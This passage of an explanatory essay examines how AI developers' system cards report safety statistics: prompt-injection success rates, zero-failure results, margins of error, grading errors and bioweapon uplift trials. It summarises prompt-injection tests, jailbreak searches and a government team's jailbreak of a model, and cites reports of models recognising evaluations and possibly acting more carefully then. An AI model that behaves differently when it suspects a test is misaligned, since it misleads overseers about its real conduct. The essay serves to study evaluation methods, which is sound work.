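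Anthropic's test of prompt injection against models that operate a computer shows this kind of clustering. Attackers made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Five attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on, all in the same scenario. If each of the 2,800 attempts had the same 5-in-2,800 chance of succeeding, each scenario would have a 30% chance of at least one success, and we would expect successes in about four scenarios.

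| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 2 of 2,800 (0.07%) | 2 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | 5 of 2,800 (0.18%) | 1 of 14 |

Fable 5.1 looks safer when the percentage is of attempts, and Opus 5 looks safer when it is of scenarios, but the numbers are too small to rank the models either way.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. An attacker who finds something that works can reuse it. Anthropic gives the example of a single email with hidden instructions, sent to a thousand inboxes. If the instructions work on an AI assistant that summarizes email, they could work on every copy of it that reads the message, so the thousand users' risks would not be independent.

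Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to be detected. A company that notices someone probing its model can block the account or fix the weakness, but most tests don't account for this.

More attempts also create more chances for grading errors. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will wrongly mark at least one of 100 safe responses. Part of a high success rate after many attempts may therefore come from grading errors.

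#### Attempts and people

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the testing company's results, labels its main misuse scores as the chance of a success "within one attempt". For its November 2026 public competition, it lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people. Of the attempts, 2.8% succeeded, and 1,179 of the people, or 26%, succeeded at least once.

The 26% is far above 2.8% because people could try many times, but far below what the formula would predict. People made more than 1,200 attempts each on average, and at 2.8% per attempt, even 200 would give a 99.7% chance of success. Some people probably made only a few attempts, and some were more skilled than others. Attack success rates also varied by model, from 0.3% to 11.4%. Neither 2.8% nor 26% predicts how a particular attacker would do against a particular model.

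Anthropic's card often states the number of attempts. In an outside test of prompt injection, attackers had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. A reader who saw only the 0.1% could underestimate the risk from an attacker who tries fifteen times by a factor of ten.

Success rates for "attacks on Fable 5.1" also depend on the type of attacker and the safeguards in place. The 9.26% rate in the coding test came from an automated attacker that Gray Swan supplied. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, which succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. The extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products reduced the stronger attacker's rate to 12.80%. Anthropic considers both versions more dangerous than a typical real attacker because they trained on the test scenarios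 themselves.

### Small percentages of large numbers

A rate low enough to reassure one user can still mean many cases across a service. Anthropic reported that certain misconduct occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". In a hypothetical set of 100 million completions, that could be nearly 10,000 cases.

| Hypothetical number of completions | Cases that a 0.01% limit would allow |
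|---|---|
| 1 million | Up to 100 |
| 100 million | Up to 10,000 |
| 10 billion | Up to 1 million |

Anthropic gives a tighter limit of 0.001% for some of the behavior, such as launching helper agents with permission checks switched off. That limit would still allow up to 1,000 cases in 100 million completions.

The limits also apply only to the internal use that Anthropic was monitoring, including records of its own tests. Its employees may give the model longer or riskier tasks than the public does, or supervise it more closely, so multiplying 0.01% by the number of completions customers receive would not produce a reliable forecast.

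A completion is also a smaller unit than most readers probably imagine. An AI agent may produce hundreds of completions during one task. If each task took 200, one hundred million completions would make up 500,000 tasks. Ten thousand cases would then affect 2% of tasks if each occurred in a different task, but a much smaller share if they were concentrated in a few long tasks that went badly wrong. Readers can't tell which happened from the count of completions alone, and the difference would matter to an employer deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised.

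An individual can also misread a rate per session. Anthropic gave 5% as the upper limit for the average share of sessions in which Fable 5's safeguards trigger. If the rate were 5% for every user, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of triggering the safeguards at least once that month. The real chance depends mainly on what that person asks about.

### Why a count can seem larger than a percentage

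Many people pay more attention to the number of cases than to the total those cases come from, which psychologists call denominator neglect. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes a study by Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein in which most people would rather have 8 chances in 100 of winning than 1 in 10, even though the odds are worse. *An indirect debiasing method* attributes such choices to a focus on the numerator, the number of ways to win, rather than the overall probability.

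Writers can encourage the mistake by leaving out the total. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* criticizes a British health service page for describing the benefit of breast screening only as about 1,300 lives saved a year. Officials can use that figure to compare screening programs, but a woman can't work out from it how likely she is to benefit. "Up to 10,000 cases of misconduct" would have the same weakness in a safety report. A regulator planning for incidents might need the count, while a customer would also need to know that it came from 100 million completions.

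Fractions also make a risk feel larger than the equivalent percentage does. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* compared several ways of writing the same probability. Relative to a percentage, "x in 100" raised the perceived risk by 11 percentage points, "x in 1000" by 13 and "1 in x" by 30.

Readers would therefore probably worry more about Fable 5.1's 0.47% failure rate on claude.ai if it were written as "1 in 213". The study gives less guidance about 0.01%, or "1 in 10,000", because the smallest risk in that comparison was 0.1% and the researchers suspected that the difference between formats shrinks as risks get smaller.

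Percentages and frequencies both have drawbacks. *What Is My Cancer Risk?*, a study of online risk calculators, notes that "N in 1000" can lead people to overemphasize a risk by "imagining the numerator", but that percentages are harder to use in complex calculations. The psychiatrist's patients understood him better when he said "out of every 10 people", because they then knew what the number was a share of. A fraction makes this clear only if the writer specifies what is being counted. "1 in 213" alone could refer to users, conversations or test prompts.

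Even experts can decide differently depending on whether a percentage counts successes or failures. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68% of 132 family doctors said they would take a drug that cut their risk of cardiovascular death over ten years by 50%. Of another 136, 18% said they would take one that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both descriptions mean that the risk falls from 2% to 1%, but the first did not state the starting and final risks.

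Similarly, a developer could say that moving from the API to claude.ai cut Fable 5.1's failures by 91%, or that it raised the harmless response rate from 94.67% to 99.53%. The first will probably sound like a bigger improvement. We can't tell why from the doctors' answers, because one question gave a relative change in deaths and the other gave the actual probabilities of survival, and either difference could have affected how they answered.

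## Zero results and margins of error

When a model never fails a safety test, its developer can truthfully report a 0% failure rate or a 100% pass rate, but the model could still fail on other prompts of the same kind. For most other results, developers report a margin of error to show how much chance could have affected the score. The usual formula for that margin wrongly gives zero when the score is exactly 0% or 100%.

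### How high the failure rate could still be

If a model has the same independent chance p of failing on each of n prompts, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n, as it is for repeated attacks. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a test would have only a 5% chance of finding no failures:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

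| Prompts with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Shortcut (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 150 | 1.98% | 2% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had refused all 150 malicious coding requests in a test without additional safeguards. The 95% upper limit on its compliance rate for requests of that kind is therefore about 2.0%. A model that complied with 2% of them would still have a 4.8% chance of refusing all 150.

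People can also misread this limit to mean that Opus 4.5 complies with 2% of such requests, or that 2% is the best guess. The true rate could be 0.5% or 0.001%, and the test can't distinguish between them.

Opus 4.5's zero failures can't show that it was better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 either. Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.7%, which is two failures in 150. If the two models were equally safe, both failures would come from the same model about half the time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 96.0%, or six failures. If it were as safe as Opus 4.5, all six would come from the same model only about 3% of the time. Anthropic called the test saturated, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to separate good models, and planned harder cases.

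The 2% limit applies only to requests like those in the first test. The same system card reports a second test of malicious coding, in which Opus 4.5 worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Testers ran 49 malicious prompts ten times each, and the model refused 77.80% of the time. With extra instructions and reminders, it refused 97.35% of the time. Without them, it failed to refuse 22.20% of the time, which is about eleven times the limit a reader would expect if they applied the first result to all malicious coding requests.

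The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 also reports a zero result. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that tried to get useful information from the model, with its safeguards on, for 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use queries (ones that could help either attackers or defenders). According to Anthropic, the attacker succeeded on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. Zero successes in 100 queries puts an upper limit of about 3.0% on the success rate for similar attackers and harmful queries. The results also don't show that the safeguards are stricter about harmful queries than dual-use ones, since the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance.

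Both calculations assume independent trials, but repeated attempts at the same scenario may not be independent. Anthropic reported that no prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 when it used a computer with extended thinking, even after 200 attempts. The other percentages in the table are consistent with the design of the later Opus 5 test, which had 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios. If every attempt is independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.11%. But if each scenario is either vulnerable or not, the test has only 14 independent results, and up to 19% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. Without extended thinking, the attacker succeeded in 28.6% of the scenarios, or four of the 14.

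### "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak"

Developers can also report a zero in words. In this sentence about Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a count of zero from a search. What a reader can conclude depends on how hard the searchers looked and what they would have counted as a finding.

Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds to what the attacker already had, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A critical jailbreak would be easy to find and use, and would work across many tasks on a model that greatly helps attackers, so many serious jailbreaks would not be rated critical.

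The card describes a substantial search:

- Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests during its 74 hours of attacks.
- 10a Labs, another outside firm, ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts and could not produce anything that attackers could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 24 scenarios with known software vulnerabilities as well as the 200 queries.
- Anthropic's own automated attacker could call the model up to 400 times in a run and go back to an earlier point after a refusal. Anthropic ran the evaluation eight times per model.

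People develop a jailbreak over many requests, so the 13,200 requests from the two firms are not independent trials. It would therefore be a mistake to add them up and apply the rule of three, which would give a limit of 0.02% of requests.

Hours are a better unit, though still crude. If testers find critical jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in 74 hours is e^(−74r). That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.04, or one jailbreak every 25 hours. So Trajectory Labs' 74 hours alone can't rule out a jailbreak that similar testers would take 25 hours on average to find. The other searches make such a jailbreak less likely, but the card doesn't give their hours.

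When a search finds nothing, its chance of detecting an existing problem matters more than its size. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a critical jailbreak exists. If the search would find an existing one 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower that to 9%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, finding nothing should lower it only to 44%.

Fable 5, the earlier model, shows how much a zero result can depend on who is searching. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a private bug bounty, which paid people for finding jailbreaks, had received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also tested the safeguards, needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of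 a malicious task, but not reliably to the end.

These results are compatible because bounty participants had to complete a whole task, while AISI's first success was only an answer to a question. The participants also had no API access for heavily automated attacks and could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic gave both restrictions as reasons for limited confidence in the zero result. In September it still reported no critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5, which doesn't mean that nobody had broken the safeguards.

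### Why zero gets extra weight

People tend to value a certain outcome much more than a nearly certain one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the certainty effect in 1979. In one of their experiments, 80% of 95 people preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. The researchers then divided both probabilities by four, which kept their ratio the same but left neither option certain. 65% then preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

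In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published a formula for the weight people give to a probability p when they decide:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For losses, they estimated γ at 0.69. With that value, the formula gives a 1% risk a weight of about 4.0% and a 2% risk a weight of about 6.2%. Cutting a risk from 1% to zero therefore removes 4.0 points of weight, while cutting it from 2% to 1% removes only 2.3, even though both changes prevent the same number of losses. The estimate comes from choices between gambles, so it may not predict how a customer would weigh a model's failure rates.

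Reducing a risk to zero can also appeal to people when it covers only part of the total risk. In a 1982 study, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein described a vaccine in two ways. In one description, a disease was expected to affect 20% of the population, and the vaccine protected half of the people who took it. In the other, there were two strains, each expected to affect 10%, and the vaccine protected completely against one and not at all against the other. Both vaccines cut a person's risk from 20% to 10%, but 57% of the people who read about the two strains said they would get vaccinated, compared with 40% of those who read the other description.

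A system card that reports 100% for child safety and lower scores elsewhere resembles the example of the vaccine with two strains. A reader may treat child safety as solved and give it too much weight in judging the whole model. On claude.ai, Opus 5 scored 100% on single harmful messages about child safety and Fable 5.1 scored 99.98%. This gap of 0.02 points could be due to chance, but it could sway a buyer more than an equal gap between 98.52% and 98.54%. Participants in the experiments were right to treat certain outcomes as certain because they were given the probabilities, but a reader would be wrong to treat a test score of 100% that way.

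### How developers compute "±"

Testers usually calculate the margin from the score p and the number of responses n:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary from one random sample of prompts to another. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Some researchers print one standard error after "±" instead of 1.96. That range covers only about 68% of the scores, so a reader needs to know which one the writer used.

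In the cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the table captions explain bold type and underlining but not "±". Readers can work out its meaning from a test whose size they know. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 88% (± 6%) of 120 conversations about elections through the API. For that test, one standard error is 3.0 points and 1.96 standard errors is 5.8, so the printed margin fits a 95% interval.

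The match also suggests that Anthropic counted all 120 conversations as independent, although they came from 12 scenarios with ten each. A model that handles one conversation in a scenario badly may be more likely to handle the others badly. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended in 2024 that testers use clustered standard errors for related questions, and found that on popular tests these could be more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors.

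For groups of ten, clustering multiplies the margin by √(1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With a correlation of 0.2, the margin for Fable 5 would grow from 5.8 points to 9.7. If all ten conversations in every scenario ended the same way, the margin would be 18.4 points. Anthropic varied the length of the conversations and the simulated users' personalities, which should reduce the correlation.

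Margins can also differ greatly within one table. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1's harmless response rate through the API as 94.67% (± 0.73%) and Fable 5's as 96.94% (± 0.21%). If both margins come from the simple formula, they imply about 3,600 responses from Fable 5.1 and 26,000 from Fable 5. The card doesn't explain why the margins differ so much. Fable 5.1's lower score alone would have widened its margin only slightly.

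### Why one score appears to pass 100%

Fable 5.1's child-safety score through the API was 99.90% (± 0.15%). That range runs from 99.75% to 100.05%, although no model can respond safely to more than 100% of prompts. The range passes 100% because the formula extends it the same distance in both directions. Near 100%, the real uncertainty is uneven, because the true rate can be much further below the measured score than above it.

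The formula gives a margin of zero at exactly 100%, because 1 − p is zero. This is probably why Anthropic's 100% entries have no margin. A reader who sees 99.90% (± 0.15%) in one row and a plain 100% in another could conclude that Anthropic is certain only of the second. The July card listed Opus 5's child-safety score as "100.00%", which made this conclusion easier to believe.

Statisticians have better methods. Edwin Wilson's, published in 1927, keeps each possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error that rate would produce. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson's, published in 1934 and called the exact interval, calculates the probability of each number of failures directly. It drops any true rate at which a result at least as high as the one observed, or at least as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance.

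Anthropic's single-message election test had 300 harmful prompts. Through the API, Mythos 5 failed none of them (a score of 100%), Fable 5.1 failed one (99.67%) and Fable 5 failed two (99.33%).

| Model | Failures in 300 | Simple formula | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 1.22% |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 | −0.32% to 0.99% | 0.06% to 1.86% | 0.01% to 1.84% |
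| Fable 5 | 2 | −0.25% to 1.59% | 0.18% to 2.40% | 0.08% to 2.39% |

The ranges are for the failure rate. The exact limit for Mythos 5 is 1.22%, while the rule of three gives 1%. The exact limit is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

The simple formula gives impossible negative failure rates and also understates the highest plausible rate. For one failure, it puts that rate at about 1%, while the Wilson and exact methods put it near 1.8%. All the Wilson and exact intervals in the table overlap heavily, so the results don't justify ranking the three models on this test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even share the same underlying model.

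A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The actual share is easy to compute for a model that fails on 1% of prompts when testers use 300 prompts each time:

| Method | Share of intervals that contain the true rate |
|---|---|
| Simple formula | 80% |
| Wilson | 97% |
| Exact | 99% |

The simple formula misses the true rate mainly because about 20% of these tests would have no failures or only one, which puts the formula's upper limit below 1%. The exact method instead gives intervals somewhat wider than they need to be.

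Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova argued in 2025 that researchers should not use the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because it often understates the uncertainty. They recommended Bayesian or Wilson intervals instead. To calculate a Bayesian interval, researchers estimate how likely each possible rate is before the test, then update those estimates with the results.

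Their advice is mostly compatible with Miller's. The normal approximation works well when a test has many successes and many failures, as Anthropic's overall test of harmful requests apparently does. When the success rate is near 100%, though, the number of failures matters more than the number of prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail only about three times on a test of 3,000 prompts, and the simple formula's intervals would again contain the true rate only about 80% of the time. The child-safety test may well have had thousands of prompts and still been too small for the formula.

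### What the margin leaves out

The margin of error accounts only for chance differences in which prompts and responses ended up in the test. It applies to a repeat with the same kind of prompts, the same grader and the same setup. Anthropic warns that scores for earlier models vary between system cards because of "routine evaluation updates", and these differences can be much larger than the printed margins.

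| Model and setting | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, API | 97.84% (its own card) | 95.86% ± 0.24% (June 2026) |
| Sonnet 5, API | 96.65% ± 0.15% (July) | 96.67% ± 0.15% (September) |
| Fable 5, API | 96.94% ± 0.21% (June and July) | 96.94% ± 0.21% (September) |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | 98.51% ± 0.14% (June and July) | 99.54% ± 0.07% (September) |

The earlier figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Section 8*, a summary of that model's system card. The model's failure rate rose from 2.16% to 4.14% between the two cards, a change about eight times the later card's margin of error. One likely reason is that Anthropic replaced its violence prompts for the June card with ones that dealt less with rhetoric and more with planning an attack, such as choosing weapons and avoiding detection. A new set of prompts can lower a score even if the model responds as it did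 before.

Fable 5's claude.ai score rose by just over one point between July and September, about seven times the earlier margin of error. The API score didn't change, so new test prompts or a new grader are unlikely to be the main cause. A change to the claude.ai system prompt is more likely. In June, Anthropic called its claude.ai results "a point-in-time snapshot" because it updates system prompts on a different schedule from its models. The share of harmless requests that Fable 5 refused on claude.ai also rose slightly, from 0.49% to 0.59%, which would fit stricter instructions. Anthropic doesn't say what caused either change.

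In the September card, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 have almost the same score. Someone who instead compared Fable 5.1's September score of 99.53% with Fable 5's July score of 98.51% would conclude that the new model fails less than a third as often. The margins of error, ± 0.08% and ± 0.14%, would make that conclusion look very secure.

The margin of error also doesn't cover grading errors. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 0.3% of harmless responses as harmful and misses 10% of the harmful ones. If the measured failure rate is 0.47%, the true rate is about 0.19%. That 0.28-point error is three and a half times Fable 5.1's margin on claude.ai. Running more prompts would shrink the margin but wouldn't correct the grading error.

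A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In its behavioral audits, Anthropic looks for signs inside a model that it has treated a situation as a test and let that affect what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports strong signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In it, cheema argues that the Mythos 5.2 card barely estimates how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The audits are separate from the tests of harmful requests, so these percentages can't be used to correct a harmless response rate. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will be too high no matter how many prompts the testers use.

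### What people take an interval to mean

If researchers drew many new samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This definition doesn't give the probability that one particular interval contains it.

In 2014, Rink Hoekstra and colleagues tested how well people understand confidence intervals. They showed 120 researchers, 442 first-year students and 34 master's students an imaginary 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4, along with six statements about it that they considered false. The researchers accepted 3.45 of the six on average, about the same as the first-year students' 3.51. 59% of the researchers accepted the statement that there was a 95% probability that the true mean was between 0.1 and 0.4.

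Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected in 2016 that some of the statements are true on a reasonable reading, since "95% probability" may refer to how often the method succeeds. Miguel García-Pérez and Rocío Alcalá-Quintana also criticized the design, because participants had to judge every statement and none was correct. They repeated the study with two correct statements added, and asked the master's students which items they would have skipped. First-year students accepted correct and incorrect statements equally often, which suggests they were guessing. Once the researchers removed answers to the items that master's students would have skipped, those students favored the correct statements.

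The original study therefore probably overstates how many people hold a definite false belief about intervals, though it is good evidence that many can't state the definition. When a test finds no failures, the supposed mistake of treating 95% confidence as a probability makes little practical difference. If every failure rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, a Bayesian calculation gives a 95% probability that Opus 4.5's rate on those coding requests is below 1.96%, close to the ordinary upper limit of 1.98%. Applying that limit to other kinds of coding requests is a much bigger mistake.

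Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, though many people assume that overlap means the difference could easily be chance. In the September card, the API score was 96.94% (± 0.21%) for Fable 5 and 96.67% (± 0.15%) for Sonnet 5, so the ranges overlap between 96.73% and 96.82%. The margin for a difference between independent scores is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, which here is 0.26 points. The scores differ by 0.27 points, just enough to be statistically significant.

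In 2005 Sarah Belia and colleagues asked published researchers to move two averages on a graph until the difference between them was just statistically significant. The researchers tended to leave the averages too far apart when the graph showed 95% intervals, and to put them too close together when the bars showed one standard error. When two models answer the same questions, Evan Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each question, because this removes variation caused by some questions being harder than others. Readers can't do this with only the two models' separate margins of error.

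In five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced trust in a number and its source only slightly or not at all. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty, and one experiment took place on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty when they saw a range. A verbal statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust more. These results are relevant to any developer who worries that printing a range makes a figure look unreliable.

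If the same is true of system cards, a developer would lose little by replacing a plain "100%" with "no failures in 300 prompts (95% interval for the failure rate: 0% to 1.2%)". The evidence for that is indirect, because most of the figures in the experiments resembled official statistics, whose publishers don't profit from a good number, and none was a perfect score. The certainty effect suggests that adding a range to 100% could change readers' impressions more than adding one to an unemployment figure, because it would show that the result was never certain.

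## Uplift estimates, thresholds and safety-case conclusions

Developers usually publish a test score to support a broader conclusion, for example that a model gives criminals little help or is safe enough to release. That conclusion also depends on assumptions about attackers, safeguards and acceptable risk, and developers rarely give a margin of error for those assumptions.

### What "below 1% uplift" could mean

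Uplift is how much better people with access to a model do at a harmful task than people without access. It can be calculated as a percentage in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same data.

Suppose a developer asks people to attempt one difficult step in making a weapon, and 200 of 10,000 succeed without the model (2.0%), while 280 of 10,000 succeed with it (2.8%). Real trials are much smaller, but with groups this large, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Suppose also that 50 people a year attempt this step, that 1 in 100 of those who succeed go on to complete an attack, and that an attack kills 10,000 people on average.

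| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in success | 2.8% − 2.0% | 0.8 percentage points |
| Relative increase in success | 0.8 ÷ 2.0 | 40% |
| Change in the probability that an attempt ends in an attack | 0.8 points ÷ 100 | 0.008 percentage points |
| Added expected harm | 50 × 0.00008 × 10,000 | 40 deaths a year |

If success rose by 0.8 percentage points in a trial, the developer could report "below 1% uplift" and a critic could report "40% uplift". Someone who knew only that the chance of a completed attack had risen by 0.008 points could also write "below 1%", although that rise is a hundred times smaller than the one the developer reported.

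Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. It becomes a percentage only when someone compares it with another quantity. In a country with 5,000 deaths a year from infectious disease, 40 more would be an increase of 0.8%, so "below 1%" would be true again. But the 40 is an average. The model adds one attack every 250 years on average, and that attack kills 10,000 people, so most years would have none of these deaths.

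The relative increase depends on the starting rate. The same 0.8 percentage points would be an increase of only 1.6% if half the people succeeded without the model. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio has no finite value. Gains can also compound over several steps. If a model raised the chance of success by a relative 40% at each of three independent steps, it would raise the chance of completing all three by 174%.

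Readers also need to know what the comparison group could use. Lee and colleagues point out that AI safety arguments often show only that a system is "no worse than baseline", and the baseline could be an internet search or another company's model. If ten successive models each gave 20% more help than the one before, each would look like a modest step, but the tenth would give about six times as much help as the original baseline.

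### Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial

Anthropic reported an uplift trial in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans with a detailed rubric. Each group had only roughly ten people.

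| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 percentage points, or by a factor of 2.53. The two decimal places make the ratio look much more certain than it is. Both averages are uncertain, and a small change in the lower one changes the ratio a lot. If "±" marks a 95% margin, a standard method for ratios gives an interval from about 1.6 to 5.4. If it marks the standard deviation of individual scores, the interval for groups of ten is about 1.8 to 3.8. If it marks one standard error, the interval has no upper limit, because the internet-only group's true average could be close to zero.

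Anthropic had estimated that uplift of 2.8 times or less on this trial would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times is below 2.8, but all three intervals include 2.8. Anthropic judged the figure too close to rule out the need for stricter protections, and released Opus 4 with them.

No model could have reached the upper threshold of fivefold uplift either. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a group with perfect scores would have shown only fourfold uplift. This can happen when a developer sets a ratio before it knows how well the comparison group will do. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, called the threshold for this experiment "absurd" and complained that Anthropic mostly didn't explain what its thresholds meant.

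A rubric score measures the quality of a plan, not its probability of success. A plan that scores 63% could have no chance of working if it gets one essential step wrong. The 2.53 uplift figure means people wrote better plans with Opus 4. It would mean two and a half times as many successful attacks only if the probability of success rose in proportion to the score, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

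### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Written plans are also weak evidence of whether someone can do the laboratory work. In 2026 the research organization Active Site published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted physical laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

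Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with 5 of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). Because the difference was not statistically significant, a hurried reader could conclude that the models gave no uplift.

The trial had only nine successes, too few to support a claim that uplift was below 1%, whether measured as a relative change or in percentage points. The ratio of the success rate with the models to the rate without them is 0.79, with a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 2.8, so the models could have cut the success rate by more than three-quarters or almost tripled it. In percentage points, the plausible range is from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher.

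If 6.6% of people succeed with only the internet, the true success rate with language models would have to be at least about 22% for groups of this size to have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate.

The other results lean slightly toward uplift. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. In an analysis added after seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. Readers would misread this trial if they took it to show "no uplift", or if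 they cited "40% uplift" without the range.

The two trials' results are compatible because one measured planning and the other measured laboratory work. Both tested models that are now more than a year old. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the company's strong biological safeguards.

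### From a test score to a decision

A safety case has to connect a figure like 2.53 to a decision about releasing a model. For Opus 4's trial, the steps look like this:

1. Test result: plans written with Opus 4 scored 63%, and plans written without it scored 25%.
2. Claim about capability: Opus 4 would help real attackers about as much as it helped the participants.
3. Claim about risk: uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, but Opus 4's true uplift might be higher.
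4. Decision: Anthropic should release Opus 4 only with stricter protections.

How well a test result reflects a model's capability depends on whether the testers got the model's best performance. Stein-Perlman gives several examples where they apparently didn't. Meta concluded from some hacking tests that a model lacked dangerous skills, but other researchers used better methods and raised its score on one set of tests from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous, but its tests did not support that conclusion. Google DeepMind changed its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

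To estimate risk from a model's capabilities, a developer has to estimate how many people would try to cause harm, what else would stop them and how much harm a successful attempt would do. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that companies usually left this step out. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It didn't explain how it had concluded this from its test results, or what results would have changed its conclusion.

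The decision also depends on how much risk people will accept, which no test can settle. Developers set thresholds partly to decide this before they know the result. But thresholds can change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated those for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the weapons threshold now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. A reader who saw "below the threshold" in two successive reports could therefore be comparing results against different standards.

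Mowshowitz takes such thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obviously risky model even if it has not technically crossed a threshold. If he is right, whether a model has crossed a threshold is a weaker predictor of what its developer will do than most readers would assume.

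Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily mean that the risk is high. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

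### "Below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence"

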